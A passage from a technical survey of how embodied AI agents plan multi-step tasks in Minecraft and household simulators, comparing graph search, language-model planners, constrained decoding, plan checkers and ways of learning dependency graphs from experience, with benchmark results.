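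When the program deals with a skill's needs, it also has to leave those that depend on place until last. Mining cobblestone, for example, requires a wooden pickaxe and stone nearby. If the program arranged for the stone first, the agent would find stone, go to the trees to make a pickaxe, and then try to mine stone that was no longer in reach. Replanning would make this worse, because each new plan would send the agent to find stone when it reached a tree, and back to the trees when it found stone.

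The published pseudocode does not specify this order. A program that followed it literally would also gather an item even when the agent already had enough, because the shortage never goes to zero in that case. Plan4MC made an iron pickaxe starting empty-handed, so the real program presumably handles both problems, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper has to fix them. The public code, PKU-RL's *Plan4MC*, includes a script that prints the initial plan for every task. A developer can read these plans before the agent moves, which is harder with a language model that writes a different plan each time.

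Finally, the search can't recognise an impossible goal. Skills for finding things have no preconditions in the graph, so the program treats them as always available. In a desert without sheep, its plan for crafting a bed would still start with finding a sheep, and the agent would look for one until its time ran out.

### Short plans and cheap plans

The search doesn't guarantee the shortest or most efficient plan, because it builds only one plan and doesn't compare it with alternatives. Under Plan4MC's rules, making a stone pickaxe from bare hands takes at least 25 steps, but the plan in the table still includes a lot of unnecessary walking. The agent leaves the forest with three logs, mines its stone and then goes back for a fourth log. A human player would cut the fourth log before leaving, or break the crafting table and take it along.

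To find the fastest plan, a program has to compare many plans. The student exercise *Craft Planning with Iterative Widening* uses almost the same recipe format as Plan4MC but adds a time to each recipe. Students first try Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores inventories in order of the time it takes to reach them, so the first one it explores that contains the goal belongs to a fastest plan. But there are too many inventories to search easily, because the algorithm treats two logs and one plank as a different state from two logs and two planks.

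The students then try iterative widening, which discards most of those inventories. First, the program keeps a new inventory only if it contains a fact that no earlier inventory did, such as "at least two sticks". If that finds no plan, the program starts again and also keeps inventories with new pairs of facts and, if that fails too, new sets of three. Most plans for tools need sets of three, because the agent must have a table, sticks and some other material at the same time. The method can find an acceptable plan quickly, but it may discard an inventory that the best plan passes through.

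A compromise is to consider only recipes that could contribute to the goal. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) describes such a planner for tasks on Minecraft's crafting screen, where the agent already has its materials and must smelt them or move them into the right slots. The planner runs a depth-first search over the recipes that lead to the target item, stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work, and returns the shortest plan it finds. It stops after 30 seconds. Its plans aren't always the shortest possible, because it searches over recipes and may miss a way to combine several moves into one.

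Dagan and colleagues compared language models with the planner. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, completed 26% of the tasks when it wrote out reasoning between actions. When it could also look up the correct recipe for any item, it completed 67% of all tasks and 31% of the hardest ones. The same lookup raised GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 10% to 23%. Missing facts therefore explain many of the failures, but even with the recipes available, Llama failed about a third of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini failed 77%.

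The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The planner solves every solvable task in the set because the researchers left out tasks it couldn't solve within 30 actions. The models also had to put each ingredient in the right square of a grid, so some failures came from poor spatial reasoning rather than a poor choice of recipes.

About a sixth of the tasks in *Plancraft* are impossible because the researchers removed a key material. A program can prove that a task is impossible by trying every relevant recipe, provided it doesn't run out of time. The language models were much less reliable. When Dagan and colleagues gave them the option to declare a task impossible, Llama 3.1 8B gave up on solvable tasks so often that its success rate on them fell from 22% to 12%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell by only two percentage points.

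### Search against a prompted planner

Yuan and colleagues compared their search with a prompted language model on 40 Minecraft tasks, ten each involving cutting trees, mining stone, mining iron ore and dealing with animals. The initial plans had between 2 and 121 steps. The language model was the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which chose interactively among the same trained skills. Each method attempted every task 30 times with the same random seeds, and the time limit was about twice what the initial plan should have taken.

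The researchers also ran the search with half the time and without replanning, so a single failed skill ended the attempt. In another version, they removed the skills for finding things. The table shows average success rates.

| | Trees | Stone | Iron ore | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 24.7% |
| Search with replanning | 41.7% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% |
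| Search, half the time | 33.7% | 16.3% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Search without replanning | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Search without finding skills | 18.7% | 9.7% | 24.3% | 17.0% |

Over all 1,200 attempts, the search succeeded 32% of the time and the language model 15%. The search did better on 31 tasks, worse on 5 and equally well on 4. It completed every task at least once, while the language model failed every attempt at 16 of them. Starting with a wooden pickaxe, the search made a stone one in 17% of attempts and the language model in none.

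The advantage was largest on the iron tasks, where the initial plans have 30 to 121 steps. This fits the idea that mistakes add up over a long plan, but plan length can't be the only cause. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the search on a wooden shovel, sword and axe, which take 10 to 13 steps, but almost always failed to make a trapdoor, a sign or a chest, which take 12 or 13.

The number of planks may explain part of the difference. The three tools take one to three planks each, not counting sticks and the table, and GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 73% for the shovel to 47% for the axe. The trapdoor and the sign take six planks each and the chest takes eight, and GPT-3.5 scored 3% on the trapdoor and 0% on the sign and the chest. A planner that often gathers too little wood would produce this pattern. However, GPT-3.5 also scored only 7% on a bowl, which takes three planks, so it must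 have made other mistakes.

Search adds little when a plan is very short. In the three-step task of getting wool, the prompted planner succeeded 76% of the time and the search 53%. With only 30 attempts each, that gap could easily be chance, as could most of the other small differences on single tasks. Even the search's lead across the whole animal group, 96 successes to 74 in 300 attempts each, is borderline, but its leads on stone and iron are far too large to be chance.

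### The value of replanning

Without replanning, the agent failed all 600 attempts at the stone and iron tasks. Its plans should have been valid, so it almost certainly failed while carrying them out. The furnace task, for instance, requires it to mine eight cobblestones. The best of Plan4MC's gathering skills succeeded 56% of the time in training, and if mining worked that often, the agent would mine all eight without a failure about 1% of the time.

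With replanning, a failed skill uses up time but doesn't end the task. If mining works half of the time, the agent needs two tries per cobblestone on average, or 16 for a furnace. Success on stone and iron tasks fell by nearly half when the time limit was halved, which supports this explanation. The drop also suggests that many attempts were still making progress when time ran out and that a longer limit would have raised the scores further.

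The table also shows that the prompted planner, which made planning mistakes but could respond to what happened, did better in all four groups than a search that couldn't replan, with 15% against 8% overall. When skills are this unreliable, reacting to failures helps more than following a correct plan once. Plan4MC's advantage comes from combining correct plans with replanning.

### How much credit the search deserves

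The experiment shows that searching an accurate graph beat GPT-3.5 at long crafting tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of searching. The search used a graph that Yuan and colleagues had corrected by hand, and a language model given the same facts might have closed much of the gap. The later goal-graph experiments by Leung and colleagues suggest this, since nearly all of their models' written plans reached the goal when the prompt included a list of materials. GPT-3.5 also dates from 2022, so its score doesn't indicate how well a 2026 model would do at the same tasks.

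Training had already narrowed the gap by late 2023. In *LLaMA Rider* (2023), a language model explored Minecraft, received feedback on which requirements its chosen skill hadn't met, and then trained on its own experience. It used Plan4MC's skills on 30 of the same tasks, leaving out the iron group. The model achieved 16 of them before training and 25 after, compared with 20 for ChatGPT and 30 for Plan4MC, though it did better than Plan4MC on some individual tasks. The figures for ChatGPT and Plan4MC come from the original experiment, so they aren't an independent replication.

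The low scores are mainly due to the controller. Even with valid plans, replanning and a generous time limit, fewer than a third of the attempts using the search succeeded. Removing the skills for finding things cut success on the tree tasks from 42% to 19%, a bigger drop than replacing the search with GPT-3.5 caused. On the iron tasks, removing those skills made almost no difference, while replacing the search cut success from 27% to 3%. A developer with a weak controller and short tasks would therefore gain more from better skills than from a better planner. The search helps most when the chain of dependencies is long.

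## Checking and constraining plans that the language model writes

Plan4MC avoids a language model's planning mistakes by using search instead of the model to find plans. Most later systems keep the model as the planner and limit the harm from its mistakes. They can do this while the model is choosing a step, after it has drafted a whole plan, or once the agent has begun to act. Constraining each choice stops a bad step before the agent takes it, but the rules must be ones a program can apply every time. Checks made during execution can use the results of the agent's actions, though by then the agent may already have made a mistake, such as picking up the wrong object.

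### Weighing a skill's chance of success

SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, never lets the language model write a step in its own words. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The model estimates how likely each description is to come next, given the instruction and the steps so far. A separate value function, learned by trial and error, estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the current state. The robot uses the skill π with the highest product:

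π* = argmax_π p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here, i is the instruction with the steps so far, ℓ_π is the skill's description, s is the current state, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds.

Suppose a robot is told to wipe up a spill and the sponge is across the room. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. From the robot's current position, picking up the sponge has a 10% chance of success and finding it has a 90% chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge first. Once it is beside the sponge, picking it up becomes feasible and has the higher product. The order of actions comes from these products, so nobody has to write a rule that the sponge must be within reach.

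The product discourages infeasible skills without forbidding them. If the model had given picking up 0.95 and finding 0.04, the products would have been 0.095 and 0.036, and the robot would have grasped at nothing. SayCan rules out invented skills, since the model can only choose from the list. But it scores only the next skill, so it can choose a feasible one that makes the goal unreachable.

### Permitting only applicable actions

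Constrained decoding turns this preference into a hard rule. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A program can set some of these to zero before the model picks one. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, use this method to keep a household agent to the actions that a PDDL model allows:

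p′(v | s, u) ∝ p(v | u) × 1[v ∈ C(s, u)]

In this formula, u is the part of the action written so far, v is a possible next token, and s is the current state. C(s, u) is the set of tokens that can still lead to an applicable action, and the bracket equals 1 if v is in that set and 0 otherwise. If the robot stands at a closed fridge with a cup in its hand, the model can write "open fridge" but can't complete "put cup in fridge". After each finished action, the program computes the new state and the new set of permitted actions.

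Every plan written this way is executable under the PDDL model, but it may still miss the goal. For example, an agent could repeatedly open and close the fridge without violating any precondition or getting closer to its goal.

The researchers therefore added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial plans and concentrates on the promising ones. At each point, it follows the token with the highest Q + U. Q is the estimated value of continuing with that token, based on the search so far. U is a bonus for tokens that the language model rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. A plan that reaches the goal receives a reward. Any other plan gets a lower score the longer it is and the farther it is from the goal, as estimated by standard planning formulas.

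The search also needs a start state, so a vision-language model first explores the rooms. The system records an object's location only if several views or a successful interaction confirm it. The table shows success rates for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, on 200 VirtualHome tasks and on the 134 tasks of ALFWorld's visual version. For each model size, every method planned from the same recorded states.

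| Planning method | VirtualHome, 4B | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Model with long reasoning | 47.0% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 16.9% |
| Constraint only | 84.0% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 78.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Constraint and search | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |

With the constraint alone, the larger model failed two thirds of the ALFWorld tasks even though its plans broke no rule. Adding search while using the same recorded states raised success to 95.5%, so the states can't explain many of these failures. Most of the plans must have been executable but did not reach the goal. VirtualHome's plans are shorter, with at most eight actions compared with up to 30 in ALFWorld, and either the constraint or search alone was enough for the larger model there.

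The remaining failures came mostly from perception, such as missing a fork that blended into the tabletop. A constraint can't help with an object that the agent never recorded. The agent also had an advantage over a home robot, because a program converted the benchmark's own formal goals for it, so it never had to work out what an instruction meant.

*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, by Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), describes a less restrictive method called GiG. When the rules are known, a program lists the valid actions and the state each would produce, and the language model chooses from the list. In Robotouille, a simulated kitchen with recipes of 10 to 63 steps, Qwen3-235B completed 93% of tasks with GiG and 74% with ReAct. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 92% with either method.

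The preview of outcomes accounts for only part of GiG's gain. On its own, it brought Qwen3 to 80%, while a warning whenever the agent returned to an earlier state brought it to 90%, and examples from past successes brought it to 95%. A one-step preview shows only an action's immediate effect, so the model still has to predict its later effects.

### Simulating a draft and sending it back

A program can also let the model finish a draft plan and then test it. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) did this in a loop for a robot that works across a whole office floor or a three-storey house. The building's scene graph was too large to show GPT-4 all at once, so the model began with a collapsed version and expanded the rooms that seemed relevant. It then wrote a plan, and a route-finding program filled in the path between rooms.

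A simulator runs the plan on the scene graph and stops at the first action that the graph doesn't allow. If the banana is in a closed fridge, the simulator returns a message such as "cannot pick up banana", and the model writes a new plan. The model can do this up to five times.

On simple tasks, all of the final plans were executable and 93.3% were correct, meaning they did what a person would do to carry out the instruction. On long tasks, 86.6% were executable and 73.3% were correct. The simulator could test whether the robot was able to open a drawer, but not whether a plan was a good answer to "Let's play a prank on Niko". The simulator also relied on objects staying where they were when someone made the map.

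### Repairing a draft without the model

Sending every error back to the model is often wasteful, because the broken precondition already shows what to do. A robot that is too far from a cup to grasp it should first go to the cup. In *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a program uses rules to make such repairs and returns to the model only the problems that the rules don't resolve.

GAVEL's plans use nine basic actions, including going to something, grasping, placing, opening, and switching an appliance on. Its rules cover whether the robot is close enough, whether its gripper is free, whether a container is open, and whether the object allows the action at all. The robot must also close whatever it opens and switch off any appliance that could be dangerous.

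Suppose the task is to put a potato on the table, and the potato is in a closed fridge. The model's draft has three steps: go to the potato, grasp it, and place it on the table. Under GAVEL's rules, the repair could proceed as follows.

| Run | Problem found | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot can't go to the potato, because it is in a closed fridge | Add "go to the fridge" and "open the fridge" at the start |
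| 2 | The robot is too far from the table to place the potato | Add "go to the table" before placing it |
| 3 | The potato is on the table, but the fridge is still open | Add "close the fridge" at the end |
| 4 | The robot is too far from the fridge to close it | Add "go to the fridge" before closing it |
| 5 | None | Accept the plan |

The three-step draft has become a valid eight-step plan without a second call to the model. The program records the versions it has tried so that it doesn't cycle through them endlessly. If an edit leads back to an earlier version, or if the rules provide no edit, the program sends the model a description of the remaining problem and has it try again.

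Wang and colleagues first tested GAVEL on 100 household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, which took 12.2 actions on average. They compared it with the language model alone, with a loop like SayPlan's, and with a version of GAVEL that repaired plans without calling the model again.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, success | Qwen3-4B, calls | Qwen3-8B, success | Qwen3-8B, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.8% | 1.0 | 41.2% | 1.0 |
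| Errors returned to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Repairs only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| GAVEL (both) | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

For the smaller model, repairing plans mechanically worked better than returning the errors to the model, and took less than a third as many calls. A model that leaves out the step of opening the fridge may also respond badly when told that the fridge is closed. For the larger model, the two methods were equally successful, but repair needed only one call.

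The second test had 500 instructions that each combined two to five tasks. Qwen3-8B alone completed 19.9% of them, the SayPlan-style loop 75.6%, and GAVEL 92.6%. GAVEL also estimates where unseen objects are likely to be and reorders the remaining tasks as it finds those objects. This shortened the robot's travel by about 5%.

Wang and colleagues then gave 100 of these instructions to two hosted frontier models as well.

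| Model | Success alone | Success with GAVEL | Planning time alone | Planning time with GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% | 23.0 s | 35.0 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% | 31.8 s | 39.3 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% | 16.5 s | 16.5 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% | 18.0 s | 18.2 s |

The frontier models' scores are low partly because an instruction counts as a failure if any of its tasks fails. The instructions contain nearly four tasks on average, so a score of 24.6% corresponds to about 70% success on each task, if failures are independent.

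GAVEL added almost no planning time, so it can rarely have called either model again. Nearly all of the models' faulty plans must therefore have needed only the mechanical repairs, such as adding a missing "go to" or "close". The study shows that frontier models still leave out required steps when they write a plan in one go. It is less clear whether they need a program to put those steps back, because models this strong might have fixed such omissions themselves after one error message, and the study didn't test them with a SayPlan-style loop.

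The test conditions favoured GAVEL. The program that scored the plans used the BEHAVIOR-1K action rules, which GAVEL's own rules closely match, and every grasp succeeded if its preconditions held. However, the scoring program agreed with a full physics simulator on all 100 single tasks. Of the 38 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed in the 500-instruction test, 21 arose before planning began, when a small model misidentified the objects the instruction involved, and only five came from plans that couldn't run.

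### Rebuilding part of a plan

When a robot fails partway through a plan, adding a step at the point of failure may not be enough, because the cause can lie several steps back. *SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) searches for that cause in a graph of actions and states. An edge from a state to an action marks a precondition, and an edge from an action to a state marks an effect.

In one example, the robot tries to pick up a tomato at step 7 and fails. The graph shows that this action requires an empty hand, and the record of past actions shows that the robot picked up a pan at step 3. The system marks only steps 2 to 8 for rebuilding, from the search for the pan to the last step that involves the pan or the tomato.

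A search program then arranges the old steps, and some new ones the language model suggests, into sequences that satisfy the graph, and the model picks one. Before carrying it out, the robot undoes the steps it can reverse, in this case by closing the fridge and putting down the pan. It can't undo slicing a tomato, so the new plan skips any irreversible step the robot has already taken.

If a step fails even though all its preconditions seem to hold, the system attributes the failure to something unexpected in the world, such as a misplaced object, and replans only the remaining steps.

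Shen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks with images and written instructions. It completed 41.3% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for replanning from the current step and 39.3% for starting again with a new plan. The lead over starting again is small, and the researchers ran each method with a single random seed. However, they reset the room by hand each time that baseline started again, which is help no real robot gets. They also list a score of 11.1% for SayCan, but it comes from an earlier paper that used GPT-3, so it is weak evidence for comparing the two designs.

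Language models can also supply the graph's preconditions and effects. If a model omits the precondition that picking up a tomato takes an empty hand, the system will misdiagnose the failure and rebuild the wrong part of the plan.

### Picking a path through several drafts

An agent can't undo some mistakes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. *TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) has the model write several plans before the agent moves, to try to avoid such mistakes.

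The model writes four draft plans and predicts the state after each action. It merges drafts wherever they reach the same state, forming a branching graph, so a plan can combine the start of one draft with the end of another. The model estimates the value of each state and the cost of each action, and an integer programming solver finds the best path within the step limit. Constrained decoding then makes the model output the chosen action. If the resulting state differs from the predicted one, the process starts again from the new state.

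With GPT-4.1-mini, TAPE succeeded in 46% of attempts at easy Sokoban puzzles, compared with 17% for an agent that wrote one plan and followed it and 5% for ReAct. When the single-plan agent sampled four plans at each step and kept the best, its success rate was 22%, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain TAPE's gain.

Using several drafts raises the chance that at least one candidate action is safe. If each of d different candidates is fatal with probability ε, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − ε^d. The single-plan agent intended a fatal action 47.7% of the time. At that rate, four independent candidates would all be fatal about 5% of the time, but TAPE still chose a fatal action 36.7% of the time, roughly what 1.35 independent candidates would give. The drafts probably often agreed on the next move or shared the same mistake.

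The solver's plan is also only as good as the graph, which the language model drew. If the graph is wrong, even the best path through it may be unsafe. Letting the model choose the path itself lowered success from 46% to 42%, a difference well within the margin of error. Removing constrained decoding lowered it to 36%. Success also fell with eight drafts instead of four, and Jeong and colleagues suspect that the model made more errors when merging the longer list.

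### Who proposes and who decides

Two earlier proposals more strictly limit what the language model is trusted to do. In LLM+P, from 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues have the model translate a written task into a PDDL problem file. A classical planner then uses this file and an existing domain file to find the plan, so the model never has to judge whether one step can follow another.

In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model generates whole plans and a set of external critics decides whether they are correct. The critics return objections to the model until a plan passes. The model can also help people write the rules the critics use, or translate a plan into the form a critic needs.

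The case for this division depends on a sound checker, one that accepts only valid plans. A system with a sound checker may fail to find a plan, but it never sends the robot an invalid one, however poor the model's suggestions. A language model that reviews its own plan can't guarantee this. SayPlan's simulator provides a partial guarantee because it tests whether a plan can run, but not whether the plan achieves what the user wanted.

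Rules that are good enough to check a plan may also be good enough to find one, which would leave the language model little to do but translate instructions. In the GAVEL study, Wang and colleagues also tested a planner that used only the differences between objects' current and desired positions. It failed on exactly the 199 instructions that required an appliance, such as washing a plate, which they take as a reason to keep the language model. But GAVEL's rules include the effects of running an appliance, so an ordinary planning program with those rules could have worked backwards from the goal of a washed plate to running the dishwasher. Neither they nor Albinhassan and colleagues tested such a program, so we don't know how much the language model's drafts contributed in either study.

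The best evidence on checking and constraining a language model's plans comes from SCLPlan, a system that combines a language model with a symbolic planner (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*). The language model proposes one action at a time with ReAct. A program checks the action's preconditions and, where it can, adds steps to satisfy them. Before each action, the symbolic planner also tries to solve the whole task, and if it succeeds, the system follows its plan instead.

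| | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Harder tasks, GPT-4o-mini | Harder tasks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35.1% | 61.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| ReAct with the precondition check | 81.3% | 97.0% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Check and symbolic planner | 99.3% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% |
| Share of actions from the planner | 81% | 77% | 2% | 6% |

In the text version of ALFWorld, the planner replaced the language model for most of the task. The model was still useful for guessing where a missing object might be, but once the agent had found everything it needed, a standard search could finish the task.

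The harder tasks were 16 household requests such as "Cook an egg", for a robot with no action called "cook". The symbolic planner found a complete plan less than 2% of the time, so the language model had to do most of the planning. The precondition check still raised GPT-4o-mini's successes from one to 11. A check requires only the preconditions of each action. A search for a whole plan also requires a formal goal and a full list of the relevant objects, which are often unavailable in a home.

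Adding the planner cost GPT-4o-mini one task and gained GPT-4o three. With 16 tasks, neither change means much.

Byrd and colleagues also ran ten tasks on a Spot robot. The full system completed all ten, the language model alone five, and the symbolic planner alone three. In one task, the robot had to place a blue bag by a traffic cone. It heard that a person nearby knew something about the bag, but that person would hand the bag over only in return for a drink. All the versions with a language model succeeded, while the symbolic planner failed because nobody could have written that bargain into its rules in advance.

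### What a checker can't do

A checker that looks only for broken preconditions misses latent failures, such as the contaminated food in the kitchen study. A checker can cover some of these hazards, as GAVEL's rule about closing what the robot opens shows, but someone has to think of each one. The checker also needs accurate information about the room. If someone finished the milk at breakfast but the scene graph still shows it in the fridge, a plan to fetch it will pass every check.

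A checker also can't produce a valid plan if the model never proposes one. If a model has the same chance of success on every attempt, enough retries with a sound checker will eventually produce a valid plan. In the GAVEL study, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 21.8% of single tasks at the first attempt. If the tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, five attempts would have raised this to 71%, even if the model had ignored the error messages. The SayPlan-style loop reached only 55.4%, so the model evidently failed some tasks on every attempt, despite the checker's feedback. Repeated rejection also doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because there may be a valid plan that the model never proposed.

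A checker can also reject plans that would have worked, for example because its formal goal is too narrow. An egg can be cooked in so many ways that Byrd and colleagues had people score their harder tasks by hand. A goal that allowed only the frying pan would rule out an egg cooked in the microwave. On the Spot robot, the version with only the precondition check completed all five tasks that the model alone had failed, but it failed three that the model alone had completed. This may be chance, since each task was attempted only once, but it is a reason to measure the failures a check causes as well as those it prevents.

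Wrongly rejected plans are harder to detect than wrongly accepted ones. If a rule leaves out a real precondition, the robot eventually tries the step and fails, and its developers can investigate. When a rule includes an unnecessary precondition, the program blocks the step or adds needless work before it, so the robot never tries the step without that precondition and the mistake stays hidden. Constrained decoding makes this worse because it prevents the model from writing the forbidden action, so the record doesn't show that the model would have chosen it.

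## Correcting a wrong dependency graph from experience

An agent with a wrong dependency graph will eventually try a step that fails, which gives it a chance to correct the graph. But steps can also fail when the graph is correct. Suppose a Minecraft agent tries to get an iron nugget and the only feedback is "failed". The graph may list the wrong ingredients, or the agent may have chosen the wrong action, such as mining for nuggets instead of crafting them. The controller may also have failed to carry out the action, for example by getting stuck in deep water on the way to the ore. The agent will discard a correct entry if it blames the graph for a controller failure, and will keep repeating a step that can't work if it blames the controller for a wrong entry.

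### Finding the cause of a failure

People who have a full recording of a failure can usually agree on its cause. *WorldFailBench* (2026) sorts recorded robot failures into planning and execution failures, and calls a failure "indeterminate" if the recording doesn't show which kind it was, for example because something hides the decisive moment. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers separately sorted 30 failed robot episodes into planning, navigation and manipulation failures. All three agreed on six of the seven planning failures.

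The reviewers labelled each episode by its original error, not by a later consequence. An agent can't easily do this while it is working. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that a failure may become visible several skills after the decision that caused it.

An agent that revised its dependency graph after every failure would often change correct rules, because many failures come from execution. *Mind2Act World* (2026) classifies each robot manipulation failure by the first error the robot didn't recover from. Execution accounted for 55% of failures when GPT-6 Astra ran the robot, and for 41% and 37% with two models that control the robot end to end.

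*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which deals with software agents, suggests a way to tell whether the planner or the executor is at fault when an agent is stuck in a loop. If the planner keeps giving the same command despite repeated errors, the planner is at fault. If it switches to other valid strategies and the results are still abnormal, the executor is at fault. An agent with a wrong dependency graph can't apply this rule by itself, because it can't tell which strategies are valid.

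### Replacing guesses after a success

A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because the change in the agent's inventory shows what the step used. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, built a Minecraft agent called DECKARD on this idea. OpenAI's Codex model first guessed the requirements of 391 items. It got the ingredients right for 66% of them, and both the ingredients and the quantities right for 55%.

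DECKARD uses the guesses to decide what to try next. It picks an item it seems able to obtain and explores until it succeeds, training a controller for each new item it has to collect. The first time it obtains an item, it replaces the guessed requirements for that item with the ones it observed. For instance, one of Codex's guesses was that an agent could collect glass without tools or crafting. DECKARD eventually crafted some glass and recorded the correct recipe.

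With a language model's imperfect guesses about dependencies, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million game steps, compared with 32 million without them. Nottingham and colleagues also gave it correct graphs that they had altered by adding false edges or deleting true ones. Even when the graph contained many errors, DECKARD still learned faster than it did without guesses. After enough failed attempts at the items that seem within reach, it starts exploring from anything it has already obtained, so a wrong guess delays it but doesn't necessarily stop it.

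However, DECKARD corrects an entry only after it has obtained the item. If a missing ingredient makes the item impossible to craft, the wrong entry stays in the graph until the agent happens to have the right materials. DECKARD also cannot distinguish failures caused by the requirements from failures caused by the action.

### Removing one item at a time

A success shows that the agent's items were enough, but not that it needed all of them. This matters little for ingredients, because crafting uses up exactly what the recipe requires. Required tools are harder to identify, because they stay in the inventory. An agent that first mines coal while carrying an iron pickaxe can't tell from this that a wooden one would have been enough.

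In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) describe an agent that learns by experiment which items an action requires. ADAM starts a game with every item it has seen so far in its inventory, takes one action several times, and records what changes. A language model then predicts which items the action needed. To test the prediction, ADAM starts again with only those items and removes them one at a time. It keeps an item as a requirement only if the action never succeeds without it, so for making planks it would keep logs and drop the crafting table.

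Yu and Lu also tested ADAM in a version of Minecraft with altered recipes. ADAM obtained a diamond in two of three trials, while none of the other agents made an iron tool. Three trials is a small number, and the comparison with Voyager, one of the other agents, was somewhat unfair because the error messages it receives, which list missing ingredients, didn't always match the altered recipes.

ADAM's bigger limitation is that it needs control over its starting inventory. A simulator can provide this, but a household robot can't start each task with every object it has seen. When Lee and colleagues, whose own agent is described below, adapted ADAM to start with nothing, they had it gather eight of every known material before trying a new item. In one of their test environments, the controller never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode, so the adapted agent never tried a new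 item. Its poor results there therefore reflect the adaptation and the controller more than Yu and Lu's original method.

### How XENON decides what to blame

XENON, an agent designed by Lee and colleagues, has to learn the requirements of 67 Minecraft items. It starts every episode empty-handed, and its only feedback is whether each step succeeded. Its initial knowledge consists of guesses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model that got only 8% of entries exactly right, and three human-written plans, one each for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond.

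When XENON obtains an item for the first time, it replaces the guess with what it observed, as DECKARD does. Its main addition is a set of rules for learning from failures. There are three possible actions for obtaining an item: mining, crafting and smelting. For each action *a* and item *v*, XENON counts the successes S(a, v) and the failures F(a, v), and applies two tests:

- If F(a, v) ≥ S(a, v) + 2, it rules the action out for that item.
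- If S(a, v) > 0 and S(a, v) > F(a, v) − 2, it accepts the action and uses it again without asking the language model.

If XENON hasn't accepted any action for an item, the language model chooses one. The prompt includes actions that worked for three items with similar names. A program takes the actions that XENON has ruled out off the list of options, so the model can't choose them again.

Once XENON has ruled out all three actions, it treats the item's requirements in the graph as wrong and deletes them. It then finds the three items with the most similar names among those it has already obtained, and combines everything they require into a new entry. The first revision lists one of each tool and four of each material, and each later revision lists two more of each material. XENON then resets the counts for that item and tries again.

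When an item's revision count exceeds three, XENON treats the item as possibly invented by the language model. XENON revises the requirements of every item that depends on it, so that an imaginary ingredient doesn't block them forever. The suspect item may still be real but hard to get, so XENON keeps it in the graph with a new requirement, eight of every material the agent has ever used up.

### One failed item

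Crafting an iron nugget shows how these rules work. The language model guessed that it takes one iron ore and a crafting table, but the agent has to make the nugget from an iron ingot. Suppose the agent has the ore and the table but no ingot, and the model picks actions in the order shown.

| Attempt | Action | Result | What XENON does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mine | Fails twice | Rules out mining |
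| 3–4 | Craft | Fails twice, for lack of an ingot | Rules out crafting |
| 5–6 | Smelt | Fails twice | Rules out smelting, blames the graph, revises the entry and resets the counts |
| 7 | Craft | Succeeds and uses up one ingot | Accepts crafting and records the ingot as the material |

The most similar items are the iron ingot, the iron pickaxe and the iron shovel. Together they require a furnace, a crafting table, iron ore, coal, sticks and iron ingots, so the revised entry lists one furnace, one table and four of each material. This is far more than the agent needs, but a revision can be wrong in many ways and still work if it includes what was missing, which here was the ingot. Once crafting succeeds, the agent removes the excess from the entry, because crafting used up only the ingot.

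Lee and colleagues also asked the language model to correct itself on the same item. They gave it the failed attempt and the recipes for the three similar items, and it returned the same wrong ingredients. When they asked it to explain why mining had failed, it wrote that the agent had no iron ore, although the inventory in the prompt listed two, and then it chose mining again.

The inventory in that example also contained two iron ingots, so the agent could have crafted nuggets straight away. XENON's rules would have led it to try crafting after at most four failures, and the success would have corrected the entry without any revision.

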